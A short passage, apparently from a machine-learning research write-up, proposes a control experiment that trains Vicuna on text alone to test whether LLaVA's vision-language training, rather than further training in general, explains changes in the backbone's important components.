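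A final control would be to train Vicuna on text alone, for as many updates as LLaVA's second stage and with answers of similar length. If the important components moved as much as they did in LLaVA, further training of any kind would be the better explanation. Movement only in LLaVA would be direct evidence that vision-language training reorganises how a backbone processes language.
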